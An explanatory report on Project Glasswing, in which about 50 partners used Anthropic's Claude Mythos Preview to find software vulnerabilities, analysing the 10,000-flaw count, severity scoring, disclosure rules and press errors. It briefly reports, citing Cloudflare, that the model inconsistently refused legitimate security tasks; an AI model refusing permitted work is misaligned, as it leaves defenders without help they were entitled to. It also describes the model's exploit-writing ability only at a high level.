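# What Project Glasswing's first partners found with Claude Mythos Preview, April to May 2026

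## What is Project Glasswing, and who received Claude Mythos Preview?

Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model from the AI company Anthropic, so that they could find security flaws in their own software before attackers did. Anthropic announced the project on 7 April 2026, and about 50 organisations, which it calls partners, took part in the first phase. On 22 May, the company published a first total of more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker could use, for example, to read private data or take over a machine.

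### The model and the decision to withhold it

Mythos Preview is a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text and can then read and write text, including computer code. Anthropic built it for general use. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that the company had not explicitly trained it for security work, and that its skill there came from broader gains in coding, reasoning and working without supervision.

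Anthropic's greatest worry was the model's ability to write exploits, which are pieces of code that use a vulnerability to do something the software ought to prevent. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model until then, found many flaws but could seldom turn one into a working attack. Carlini and colleagues measured the difference on a set of flaws in the Firefox 147 web browser, all of which were fixed in the next version. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 in the same experiment. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program overnight, and had a complete exploit by morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives this ability as one of the main reasons for the limited release.

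Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, argues that the skills that help a defender would help an attacker just as much if anyone could buy access. Anthropic therefore offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that restrict its use to cybersecurity. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous models, did not require these limits.

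On launch day, the software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, raised the suspicion that Anthropic was calling its model too dangerous to sell in order to win attention, but still thought the caution justified. Willison checked one of Anthropic's examples, a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD, and found a fix dated 25 March in code that was indeed about 27 years old. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, also tested the model, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The restriction did not last long. By 9 June, Quartz (2026) reported, Anthropic was selling a public model, Claude Fable 5, at well under half of Mythos Preview's price.

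### The launch and its terms

In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement, the company listed twelve participants by name. One of the twelve is Anthropic itself. The other eleven are:

- Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud services and operating systems much of the world runs on
- Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA, which make chips, network equipment and the software that goes with them
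- CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products
- JPMorganChase, the only bank on the list
- the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that supports open-source software, meaning software whose code anyone may read and reuse

Anthropic said it had also extended access to more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. Adding these to the other eleven gives slightly more than 50, which fits the "roughly 50 initial partners" that Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) mentioned when the company added about 150 more organisations in June.

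Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, which covered the cost of using the model during the trial. Customers normally pay by the token, a fragment of a word, and Anthropic set the price after the trial at $25 per million tokens that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes. Even at the higher rate, $100 million pays for 800 billion tokens, so cost was unlikely to keep many partners from running large searches. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source organisations to help volunteer maintainers respond to what AI models were finding. Of this, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation.

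In return, Anthropic expected partners to find and fix weaknesses in their most important systems. It said the work would probably include searching for vulnerabilities in software on their own machines, testing finished programs without consulting the source code, securing endpoints (the laptops, phones and servers that connect to a network), and running penetration tests, which are simulated attacks on a working system. Partners could scan open-source code as well as their own. Anthropic asked them to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

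Partners began using the model at different times. Many had already used it for several weeks by the announcement on 7 April. Others started later. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated 18 May, says the company was invited only "a few weeks ago". The results Anthropic described in May as coming "after one month" were therefore from partners that had used the model for different lengths of time.

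### The partners that Anthropic did not name

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for millions of websites and other internet applications, is the clearest case of an unnamed partner identifying itself. It said it had joined Glasswing and run Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. It also said that the version it received lacked the extra safeguards of Anthropic's public models, but that the model still sometimes refused legitimate security tasks, and did so inconsistently.

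Oracle, the database and cloud company, wrote that it had access to Mythos Preview and was using it on its own products, but did not mention Glasswing. It was still almost certainly a member, because Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), cites Oracle's faster repairs in its section on partners and outside testers.

It is harder to tell which banks were among the first 50. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos as US Urges* (2026) reported on 10 April, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were testing the model. Goldman's chief executive, David Solomon, soon discussed the bank's work with Anthropic on an earnings call, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Is Using Mythos, Working With Anthropic on Cyber Risks* (2026). Techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's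 Mythos as global regulators review risks* quotes Morgan Stanley's Ted Pick telling analysts that "we are permissioned on Claude Mythos Preview", and cites a single unnamed source who said Bank of America had been in Glasswing from the start. Anthropic has referred to "one of our Glasswing partner banks", which implies that JPMorganChase was not the only one. But having access to the model may not be the same as being among the first 50, and without a full list an outsider cannot tell whether a bank that got access in mid-April was one of them.

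Four organizations named in accounts of Glasswing were not among its first partners. Anthropic listed Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, as an external tester, not a partner. Okta, Samsung and the New York Stock Exchange joined in the June expansion, according to unnamed sources cited by the *Financial Times* and relayed in SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release*.

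### From discovery to installation: an invented flaw

To understand the partners' results, readers need to know what happens to a flaw after someone spots it. Suppose a partner sells a mail server, the program that receives and stores a company's email, and customers install it on their own machines.

The partner has built a harness around Mythos Preview, ordinary software that gives the model tasks and tools, stores its results and checks them. On 20 April the model works through the code that handles attachments and reports that the program reserves 256 bytes of memory for an attachment's file name but never checks how long the name is. A longer name would spill over into neighbouring memory. This report is a finding, the term for a suspected vulnerability, whether or not anyone has confirmed it. The model also writes a proof of concept, code that demonstrates a vulnerability by triggering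 it. Its short script feeds a 300-character name to the attachment code, which crashes.

An engineer then has to triage the findings, which means deciding which are real, how serious they are and which to fix first. The crash alone doesn't prove that the vulnerability is real, because another part of the mail server might shorten long names before they reach the faulty lines. If so, no attacker could use the flaw, and the finding would be a false positive. To check, the engineer sends a real email with an overlong attachment name to a complete test server. The server crashes, so the vulnerability is real.

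The engineer then rates the flaw's severity, or how much harm it could do, as low, medium, high or critical. Many companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a published formula that gives a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and anything above that is critical. The score depends partly on whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, whether they need a password, and what they could read, change or shut down. Under version 3.1, a flaw that only lets an attacker without a password crash a server remotely scores 7.5. If it also let the attacker take full control of the server, it would score 9.8.

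Scoring each flaw separately can be misleading, though. For example, the model might find a second, minor flaw that reveals how the server arranges its memory. An attacker who knew about both might combine them into an exploit chain, an attack that uses several flaws together, and take control after all.

The partner's programmers write a patch that adds the missing length check. They test that ordinary mail still arrives and release the new version on 12 May. On the same day, the partner publishes an advisory, a public notice of the vulnerability and its fix. The advisory includes a CVE, a public identifier in the form CVE-year-number. One CVE may cover several related issues, so the number of CVEs may differ from the number of flaws.

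The customers are at risk until they install the new version. Oracle says it applies fixes itself in the cloud services it manages, but customers who run Oracle software themselves must plan, test and install each update. Customers of the invented mail server must also install updates themselves. The patch creates a new risk for those who delay, because an attacker can compare the old version with the new one, see which lines have changed and work back to the flaw. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could do this too, and could write exploits for flaws that were already public but not yet widely patched.

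### The 90 days and the 45 days

Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a vulnerability tells the software's maker before the public, so that a fix can be ready. According to Anthropic's May report, the finder usually publishes 90 days after discovery or, if a patch appears sooner, about 45 days after the patch. The 90-day deadline pressures makers who might otherwise leave a flaw unfixed, and the 45-day delay gives users time to install the patch before attackers can read a full description. Without a patch, the mail-server flaw found on 20 April would become public on 19 July. With the patch of 12 May, the technical details would follow around 26 June, though customers would already know from the advisory that the problem existed.

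The details vary, even within Anthropic. Carlini and colleagues counted from when Anthropic reports a flaw to the software's maker, and gave 90 plus 45 days as the outer limit for publishing full details. Garrity, of the security firm VulnCheck, objected in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the company's written policy contradicted itself. Anthropic promised in one sentence to share details after 90 days or on the release of a patch, whichever came first, and in another to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. The two are compatible if the first concerns a basic notice and the second the complete description, but the policy did not make this explicit. It also allowed a 14-day extension for a maker who was making progress. Anthropic has since shortened the periods. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered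 vulnerabilities*, the limit for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027 is 30 days for high and critical severity and 45 days for the rest.

That policy covers flaws that Anthropic discovers. When a partner searches its own product, no outside researcher is waiting to publish if the repair takes too long. Anthropic still gave the convention as its reason for offering totals and examples in May instead of a detailed account. The dates partly support this, since 22 May was 45 days after the launch and an unpatched flaw from 7 April was only halfway to its 6 July deadline.

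### Timeline, 7 April to 22 May 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Project Glasswing, names eleven outside partners and says that more than 40 other organisations have access.
- 10 April: Bloomberg reports that four more large American banks are testing the model, with encouragement from the Trump administration.
- 16 April: Pip White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, says that British financial institutions will get access within a week, as reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026).
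- Mid-May: Anthropic starts telling partners that they may disclose their part in the programme and share findings outside it, according to Quartz (2026).
- 18 May: Cloudflare publishes its account of using Mythos Preview.
- 22 May: Anthropic reports that the partners have found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity.

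## What does the count of more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities include?

The total covers flaws of high or critical severity that about 50 partners found in their own software. Anthropic did not say who rated the flaws, how many the partners had confirmed, or how many each partner found. Anthropic also scanned open-source projects itself and counted the flaws it found there separately, but several news outlets mixed up the two counts.

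### Who found them

Anthropic stated the total twice in its 22 May report, crediting it differently each time. It first wrote that "we and our approximately 50 partners" had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. It later wrote that most partners had each found hundreds "in their software" and credited the partners together with more than ten thousand, without including itself.

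Both statements can be true: if the partners alone found more than 10,000, the partners and Anthropic together did too. The later wording is the better guide because Anthropic used it again on 2 June, when it announced the programme's expansion and credited the 10,000 to the partners alone.

The total excludes two other large numbers in the May report. As an external tester of Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that Anthropic had just released, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, but they used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already publicly available.

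### How the total might divide among the partners

Ten thousand vulnerabilities across 50 partners is an average of 200 each. Anthropic gave an individual count for only one partner, Cloudflare, which had found 2,000 bugs. Only the 400 of high or critical severity count toward the total. That is about twice the average per partner, but at most 4% of the total.

Anthropic's claim that most partners found hundreds narrows the possibilities for the rest. Most of 50 is at least 26, and "hundreds" ought to mean at least 200. Those 26 partners would then have found at least 5,200 vulnerabilities, which leaves up to 4,800 of the 10,000 to divide in any way at all. These are three of the possible splits, if the total is exactly 10,000:

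| Split | Partners that found hundreds | Other partners |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 50 with 200 each | none |
| A few large counts | 26 with 200 each | 4 with 1,000 each, 20 with 40 each |
| One dominant partner | 26 with 200 each | 1 with 4,800, 23 with none |

A single company could thus have found nearly half of the 10,000, but not nearly all. How the finds were split among the partners also affects how typical the average is. Companies such as Microsoft and Google own far more code than most of the others, so one might expect a few of them to have found thousands each. If they did, and the total is only a little above 10,000, many of the remaining partners must have found very little, perhaps because they started late. If they did not, the partners' counts were surprisingly similar.

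All this depends on how strictly Anthropic used its words. If a partner with 100 vulnerabilities counts as having found "hundreds", the 26 partners could have found as few as 2,600 between them, and one company could have found as many as 7,400. "More than ten thousand" also sets no upper limit.

TechRadar's *Anthropic claims Mythos has found over ten thousand major security vulnerabilities* quotes Anthropic's claim about "most partners" correctly in its headline, but the article's text omits "most", which makes it appear that all of the roughly 50 organisations found hundreds each. If they had, the vulnerabilities would have to be split almost evenly, since 50 partners with 200 each already make 10,000. Under Anthropic's wording, almost half of the partners could have found few or none.

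### What Anthropic left unsaid

In May, Anthropic withheld some details that would not have helped attackers. Without them, it is hard to know what each item in the count of more than 10,000 represents.

The largest gap in Anthropic's account is how severity was rated. Anthropic did not say whether the model, the partner or an outside firm rated a flaw high or critical, or whether all the partners used the same scale. Small differences in judgement can change whether a flaw is counted. The invented mail-server flaw scored 7.5 under CVSS. If the engineer decided that the attacker would have to log in first, the score would fall to 6.5, which is medium, and the flaw would not be counted.

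Raters can disagree widely about severity, as they did in Anthropic's open-source work. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis cited by the security firm VulnCheck found that Claude rated 91.5% of vulnerabilities high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity objected in June that Anthropic published severity ratings for its open-source findings without the CVSS measurements that would explain them. Anthropic published neither individual ratings nor CVSS measurements for the partners' findings.

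It is also unclear how many of the 10,000 vulnerabilities the partners had confirmed. Anthropic wrote that the partners had "found" them, but for its own open-source scan it wrote more cautiously that the model had found what it "estimates are" 6,202 serious vulnerabilities. This difference may mean that the partners had checked their findings first, but Anthropic did not say so. Cloudflare had evidently checked at least some of its findings, since it judged its false positive rate to be better than that of human testers.

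Anthropic described a later count more clearly. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 "verified" vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scan added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total, about a quarter, were rated high or critical. These figures make the May count more plausible but cannot confirm it, because the later count covers two more months and may include organisations that joined in June. The later count also relies on a survey that only 33 organisations answered, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*.

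Duplicates could make the total too high. Large companies build their products on many of the same open-source components. If three partners each found the same flaw in a shared encryption library, adding up their reports would count it three times. Anthropic did not say whether it had checked for duplicates, which would have required technical details from each partner.

Duplicates were common even in Anthropic's own open-source scan, where one organisation held all the records. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows two duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger in September and more than 1,600 in November, when they made up more than a fifth of its 7,349 entries. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company stopped counting these duplicates, and its published number of reports to maintainers fell. Removing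 duplicates could also lower the partners' total, though outsiders cannot tell by how much.

Some flaws might appear in both the partners' total and Anthropic's open-source scan, since Anthropic let partners use the model on open-source code too. Some partners also maintain open-source programs. Cisco, for example, maintains the antivirus program ClamAV, and Anthropic's list of flaws from the scan includes three in ClamAV. If Cisco found the same flaws and counted ClamAV as its own software, they would be in both counts.

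Anthropic did not say how much code the partners searched, so the total could describe software in poor or very good condition. Ten thousand serious flaws would be one in every 10,000 lines if the partners searched 100 million lines, but one in every million if they searched 10 billion. Cloudflare's figure of more than fifty repositories is only a rough guide to the amount of code, because a repository can hold a few hundred lines or several million.

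### The separate scan of open-source software

Anthropic began scanning open-source software with an early version of Mythos Preview in February, two months before it announced Glasswing. By 22 May it had scanned more than 1,000 projects. The model had produced 23,019 findings and rated 6,202 of them high or critical.

People then checked 1,752 of the 6,202. Six outside security firms did most of this work, and Anthropic did the rest. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real vulnerabilities and agreed that 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. So out of every 100 checked findings that the model had called serious, about 62 were real and serious, 28 were real but less serious than the model had rated them, and 9 or 10 were false positives.

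From these rates, Anthropic estimated that the 6,202 findings would yield nearly 3,900 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. It described these as "in addition to" what the model had found for the partners. This is the report's clearest statement that the two counts are separate.

Applying the same rates to the partners' total makes sense only if the partners, like Anthropic with its 6,202, counted findings that nobody had yet checked. At 62.4%, about 6,240 of the 10,000 would then be real and serious. If the partners had already removed the false positives and corrected the severity ratings, applying the rates would subtract the same errors twice, and the right number would still be 10,000.

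Even if the partners had counted unchecked findings, their rates could be higher or lower than Anthropic's. The reviewers had checked 28% of the findings that the model rated high or critical, and Anthropic did not say how it chose them. If it picked the most convincing ones, Anthropic's rates are too high even for the rest of its own scan.

The reviewers also defined a real vulnerability generously. In Anthropic's figures, a flaw counts as valid even if someone has already reported it, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because, for example, attackers can seldom reach the faulty code. A partner might leave such a flaw out of its own count, because it can see more easily than an outside firm whether the faulty code ever handles data from the internet.

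As of 22 May, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 1,900 reviewed findings, of which 1,726 were valid (Anthropic, 2026). These numbers cover all severities, whereas the similar figures of 1,752 and 1,587 cover only findings that the model had rated high or critical. By 2 November, the dashboard had 37,966 findings, including some from other Claude models (Anthropic, 2026). None of these numbers measures what the partners found in their private code.

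### Mistakes in the press coverage

The Hacker News (2026) reported more than 10,000 vulnerabilities and wrote that "of these vulnerabilities" 6,202 were in open-source projects. That would leave about 3,800 for the partners, an average of 76 each. This would contradict Anthropic's claim that most partners had found hundreds, since 26 partners with 200 each would have found 5,200. The article also combined the dashboard's 1,726 valid findings, which cover all severities, with the 1,094 that reviewers had confirmed as high or critical.

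Open Source For You's *IBM Joins Project Glasswing Amid 10,000+ Flaw Discovery* reports that all 10,000 flaws were in open-source software. A few lines later, it gives 6,202 as the number of serious flaws in the open-source projects, so its figures are inconsistent. It also calls the 10,000 "critical", although some are rated high, a lower severity.

Business Today's *Anthropic Project Glasswing* correctly credits the 10,000 to the partners, but it presents the 23,019 open-source findings as everything the model had flagged. It also describes the 1,752 reviewed findings as extra vulnerabilities that the model had found independently, when they were the part of the 6,202 that people had checked.

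Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* is the most misleading version because it mixes the partners' results with those of the open-source scan. It starts with 10,000 flaws in open-source projects, narrows them to 6,202 serious ones and ends with 97 patches. But the partners found the 10,000 flaws, and the 97 patches came from the open-source scan, which started with 23,019 findings. The article therefore doesn't show how many of the partners' flaws had patches.

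Its headline also wrongly calls the vulnerabilities CVEs, since most of the partners' findings were still private and so had no public identifier. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks CVEs from 21 large organisations, warns that its figures leave out vulnerabilities that people have discovered but not disclosed.

Anthropic may have added to the confusion by writing on its dashboard that it had "disclosed" 1,596 open-source vulnerabilities by 22 May. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, pointed out that this meant Anthropic had reported them to the maintainers, not made them public. Only 88 had a CVE or another public advisory by then.

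Some outlets kept the numbers separate. TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* attributes the 10,000 to the organisations invited to use the model. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) mainly covers the open-source scan and distinguishes unchecked findings from confirmed ones.

The mix-up also affected judgements of whether Glasswing was working. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it strange that almost none of the vulnerabilities had patches, but the May report gave overall patch counts only for the open-source scan. In November, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the whole project had led to only 217 fixes. That number comes from Anthropic's open-source ledger, which, as KIberblick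 noted, omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

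## Which kinds of software had flaws?

The partners make most of the kinds of software that a large organisation runs, from firewalls to databases, but Anthropic did not break down their 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by kind of software. Cloudflare accounts for 400 of them. *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks, a partner that makes security products, reports 75 flaws of all severities. Even if all 75 were serious, the two companies would account for less than 5% of the total.

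In its May report, Anthropic gave no findings for nine of the eleven outside partners it had named at launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and NVIDIA. It mentioned Cisco only for publishing a specification that other companies can use to build a testing system like Cisco's. The nine may still have found flaws, since Anthropic also said that most partners had each found hundreds of serious vulnerabilities.

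| Kind of software | Partner | What is known | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet infrastructure | Cloudflare | The systems it searched; 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious | Cloudflare for the systems, Anthropic for the numbers |
| Security products | Palo Alto Networks | 26 CVEs covering 75 flaws | Palo Alto Networks |
| Operating systems | Microsoft | Larger batches of patches to come | Anthropic, quoting Microsoft |
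| Databases and business applications | Oracle | Faster discovery and repair, without numbers | Anthropic |
| Cloud services | Oracle, Palo Alto Networks | Both fixed flaws, without numbers | Anthropic and Palo Alto Networks |
| Banking | One unnamed bank | A fraud prevented, but no software flaws | Anthropic |

### Internet infrastructure

Cloudflare searched four main parts of its network, which it calls the runtime, the edge data path, the protocol stack and the control plane. The runtime runs programs that customers upload to Cloudflare's machines. The edge data path is the code that visitors' traffic passes through on its way to a website. The protocol stack follows the rules computers use to exchange data, such as those for encrypted web pages, and the control plane sends settings to the rest of the network.

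Anyone on the internet can send traffic to the edge data path and the protocol stack, so attackers may be able to exploit a flaw there remotely. A flaw in the control plane is usually harder to reach but could affect many websites at once. Cloudflare did not say how many flaws it found in each part. Anthropic gave the total of 2,000 bugs and said only that they were in Cloudflare's "critical-path systems".

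Cloudflare also searched open-source projects it depends on, so some of the 2,000 bugs may be in code that other people maintain.

### Operating systems, databases and cloud services

The only evidence Anthropic offered about operating systems was Microsoft's forecast that its batches of patches would keep growing for some time. The forecast does not show how many flaws Mythos Preview found, or whether they were in Windows or another Microsoft product. Cybersecurity Dive reported in May that Microsoft had found 16 new vulnerabilities in its networking and login software, including four critical ones that let an attacker run code remotely, but it did not connect them with Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported no results for Apple or Google, which make the other most widely used operating systems.

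Oracle makes databases and business applications for work such as accounting and payroll. Anthropic wrote that Oracle was finding and fixing vulnerabilities several times faster than before "across its products and cloud", but did not distinguish between databases, applications and cloud services.

Flaws in cloud services are the hardest for outsiders to count, because the maker can often fix them without telling anyone. Palo Alto Networks' *Product Security Assurance and Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* states that the company publishes no advisory for such a flaw if customers don't need to act. The company said in May that it had patched all the important vulnerabilities in its cloud services, which implies that it had found some, but it didn't say how many. If Amazon and Google work the same way, a large share of the 10,000 flaws could be in cloud services and have no public record.

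### The bank that stopped a fraudulent transfer

Anthropic's only example from a bank was an attempted wire fraud, not a software flaw. An attacker had broken into a customer's email account and made phone calls under a false identity. Mythos Preview helped the bank, a Glasswing partner, detect and stop the $1.5 million transfer.

The attacker was trying to deceive people at the bank, and Anthropic described no vulnerability in the bank's software. Anthropic presented the case as an example of other security work, so it does not belong in the count of 10,000. Anthropic did not name the bank, explain what the model did, or say whether the bank's ordinary fraud checks would have caught the transfer anyway.

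Banks write a great deal of software themselves, including payment systems and mobile apps. Anthropic did not say how many flaws JPMorganChase or any other bank had found in it.

### Palo Alto Networks' scan of its own products

Palo Alto Networks sells security software, including firewalls, which filter the traffic entering and leaving a network. A flaw in a firewall is especially serious because the firewall stands between the internet and the systems the customer wants to protect.

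Palo Alto Networks began testing Mythos Preview on 7 April. By 13 May it had finished a first scan of more than 130 products and announced 26 CVEs covering 75 flaws. The company said it had also used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model from OpenAI, and that AI models were responsible for "the majority" of the findings. It did not say which model found which flaw, or which flaws its staff had found without AI.

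The 75 flaws are far fewer than the hundreds Anthropic attributed to most partners. Palo Alto Networks may have been an exception, or it may have found more flaws than it announced. The 75 probably exclude flaws it repaired in its cloud services. The company said it also left out flaws in the products of CyberArk, a security firm it had bought, because CyberArk announces them separately. Palo Alto Networks' policy also allows it to fix some minor flaws without an advisory.

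### Five times or seven times the usual number

Reports of the May results give two different ratios because they are based on different counts. Palo Alto Networks normally publishes fewer than five CVEs a month, so the 26 it published in May were more than five times the usual number. Anthropic used this ratio when it wrote that Palo Alto Networks' latest release had "over five times as many patches as usual".

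Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* counts 75 individual flaws instead. Palo Alto Networks usually finds and discloses 5 to 10 a month, so 75 is 7.5 to 15 times its usual monthly number.

Both ratios compare an unusual month with ordinary ones. The May results came from the company's first full AI scan, which could find flaws that had been in the code for years. Later scans of the same code would have fewer old flaws left to find.

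In *Frontier AIモデル活用による脆弱性対応プロセス* (2026), a notice for its partners in Japan, Palo Alto Networks nevertheless predicted that future monthly batches would be about as large as the one in May. According to the company's list of advisories, the batch of 14 October contained 12 CVEs for its own products, about half the May number but more than twice the old monthly volume.

### The flaws by product and type

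The company published 23 CVEs on 13 May, along with one bulletin about its web browser that passed on fixes from Chromium, the open-source project the browser is built on. The table groups these 24 entries by product, using the company's own list.

| Product | What it does | CVEs | Types of flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAN-OS | Runs the company's firewalls | 8 | Login bypass (2), memory errors (2), denial of service, command injection, forged server requests, malicious script in a web page |
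| Prisma Access Agent | Connects staff devices to a cloud security service | 4 | Faulty certificate check, permission bypass, excess privileges, information leak |
| GlobalProtect app | Connects remote staff to their company's network | 3 | Faulty certificate check, memory error, excess privileges |
| Trust Protection Foundation | Manages digital certificates and keys | 3 | Database injection, permission bypass, information leak |
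| Prisma SD-WAN | Connects branch offices | 2 | Faulty certificate check, denial of service |
| WildFire appliance | Analyses suspicious files | 1 | Reading and deleting files |
| Chronosphere Chronocollector | Collects monitoring data | 1 | Information leak |
| Broker VM | Links a customer's network to cloud security tools | 1 | Poor checking of input |
| Prisma Browser | Web browser for companies | none (1 bulletin) | Fixes from Chromium |

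PAN-OS had the most CVEs, including all three that the company rated high severity. Two of these were memory errors, one in the code that answers requests for internet addresses and the other in the code that sets up encrypted connections. Either could let an attacker without a password run code on the firewall. The third let an attacker get past the login when a customer used a particular cloud login service.

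The most common problem across all the products was a failed check of identity or permission, with seven of the 23 CVEs. Three of these seven involve certificates, the digital documents that prove which computer is at the other end of a connection. If a program doesn't check them properly, an attacker who can intercept the traffic may be able to pose as the real server.

Seven of the 23 titles use the plural "vulnerabilities". Entries like these help explain how so few CVEs could cover 75 flaws, but the company did not publish how many flaws each one included.

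### Three missing CVEs

The company announced 26 CVEs, but the security blog flyingpenguin found only 23 in the company's advisories. The company's list confirms the lower number. The CVEs run from CVE-2026-0238 to CVE-2026-0265, a block of 28 numbers, and flyingpenguin found no advisory for five of those numbers. The blog suggested that the company might be withholding some until another vendor was ready, but could not confirm this.

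The blog also found a problem with the exclusion of CyberArk. Three of the 23 published CVEs are in Trust Protection Foundation, which Palo Alto Networks labels a CyberArk product. That leaves 20. Even if all five missing numbers belonged to other products, the block would contain only 25 CVEs outside CyberArk. So either the 26 included some CyberArk flaws, or at least one of the 26 had a number outside the block.

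This inconsistency makes little difference to the size of the increase. Even 20 CVEs would be more than four times the usual monthly number, which is below five.

### Why the same batch has three high flaws or 21

Palo Alto Networks rated three of the 24 entries high severity, 20 medium and one low. But 21 of them have a CVSS score of 7.0 or more in flyingpenguin's table, which would normally make them high or critical. Both counts are correct, because they use different CVSS scores.

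Palo Alto Networks uses version 4.0 of CVSS, which can give a flaw more than one score. The base score depends only on the flaw. The threat score also depends on whether anyone has attacked the flaw or published code for doing so. If nobody has, the threat score is lower than the base score. The company explains in *CVE-2026-0257 PAN-OS*, one of its May advisories, that its severity labels follow the threat score. In its audit, flyingpenguin put base scores next to these labels without explaining the difference.

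Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2026-0262 PAN-OS* describes flaws that let an attacker without a password stop a firewall from working by sending it specially made traffic. The base score is 8.7, which is high, but the company knew of no attacks, so the threat score is 6.6 and the label is medium. The scores of the three flaws labelled high were lowered in the same way. Their base scores of 9.2 would make them critical, but the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (2026) lists all three at 7.2, near the bottom of the high range.

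A label can also depend on how a customer has set up the product. MITRE's *PAN-OS* (2026), the official CVE record for the login bypass, gives the flaw a score of 7.2 if the firewall's management page is open to the internet, 4.8 if only one trusted computer can reach the page, and 2.7 if the customer uses the faulty login only elsewhere. The company used the worst case on its website and labelled the flaw high. In an email to customers the same day, it labelled the flaw low, perhaps because the email used the 2.7 score. The email also labelled one of the other two high flaws medium.

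The same 24 entries therefore produce very different counts:

| Method | Critical | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base scores | 3 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Labels on the website, 13 May | 0 | 3 | 20 | 1 |
| Labels in the email, 13 May | 0 | 1 | 21 | 2 |

The labels can change later, too. CVE-2026-0257 is a flaw in the part of PAN-OS that lets remote staff connect to their company's network. Some customers let users reconnect without logging in again by storing a cookie, a small piece of data, on their computers. The firewall did not check these cookies properly, so an attacker could connect without permission. The company first gave the flaw a threat score of 4.7 and labelled it medium. According to Rapid7 (2026), a security firm that investigates attacks, attackers were using it by 17 May, four days after the advisory appeared. On 29 May the company raised the score to 7.8, the same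 as the base score, and changed the label to high. The batch then had four high entries instead of three, although the flaw was no more dangerous than before.

The choice of score matters for Anthropic's total of 10,000 because a flaw that a partner has just found in its own code will seldom have a record of attacks. A partner that uses threat scores will therefore rate almost all its new findings lower than one that uses base scores. Anthropic did not say which scores the partners used. Palo Alto Networks has three serious entries under threat scores and 21 under base scores, but the difference could be much smaller or larger for other partners.

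### Were the flaws too familiar to be impressive?

In flyingpenguin's view, the May batch did not show a leap in ability. Memory errors, faulty certificate checks and command injection are well-known types of flaw, and commercial programs such as Coverity, which examine code without running it, have found them in similar products for more than twenty years. According to the blog, nine of the 24 entries also have conditions that make an attack harder. Three require an administrator's login, two require access to the victim's computer, three require the attacker to intercept traffic, and one depends on a setup that the company advises against.

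Palo Alto Networks accepts part of this argument, writing that AI models had so far found "new attacks, not new attack techniques". A familiar type of flaw can still be hard to find in a particular program. The invented mail server had a kind of memory error that programmers have known about for decades, but it was difficult to notice that one length check was missing from a large body of code.

The real flaws had also survived earlier testing. According to its policy, the company regularly tests its products and hires outside firms to attack them. However, neither the company nor flyingpenguin has published a comparison with an older scanning program on the same code. Such a program might have missed the flaws or reported them in a long list of warnings that nobody had time to check.

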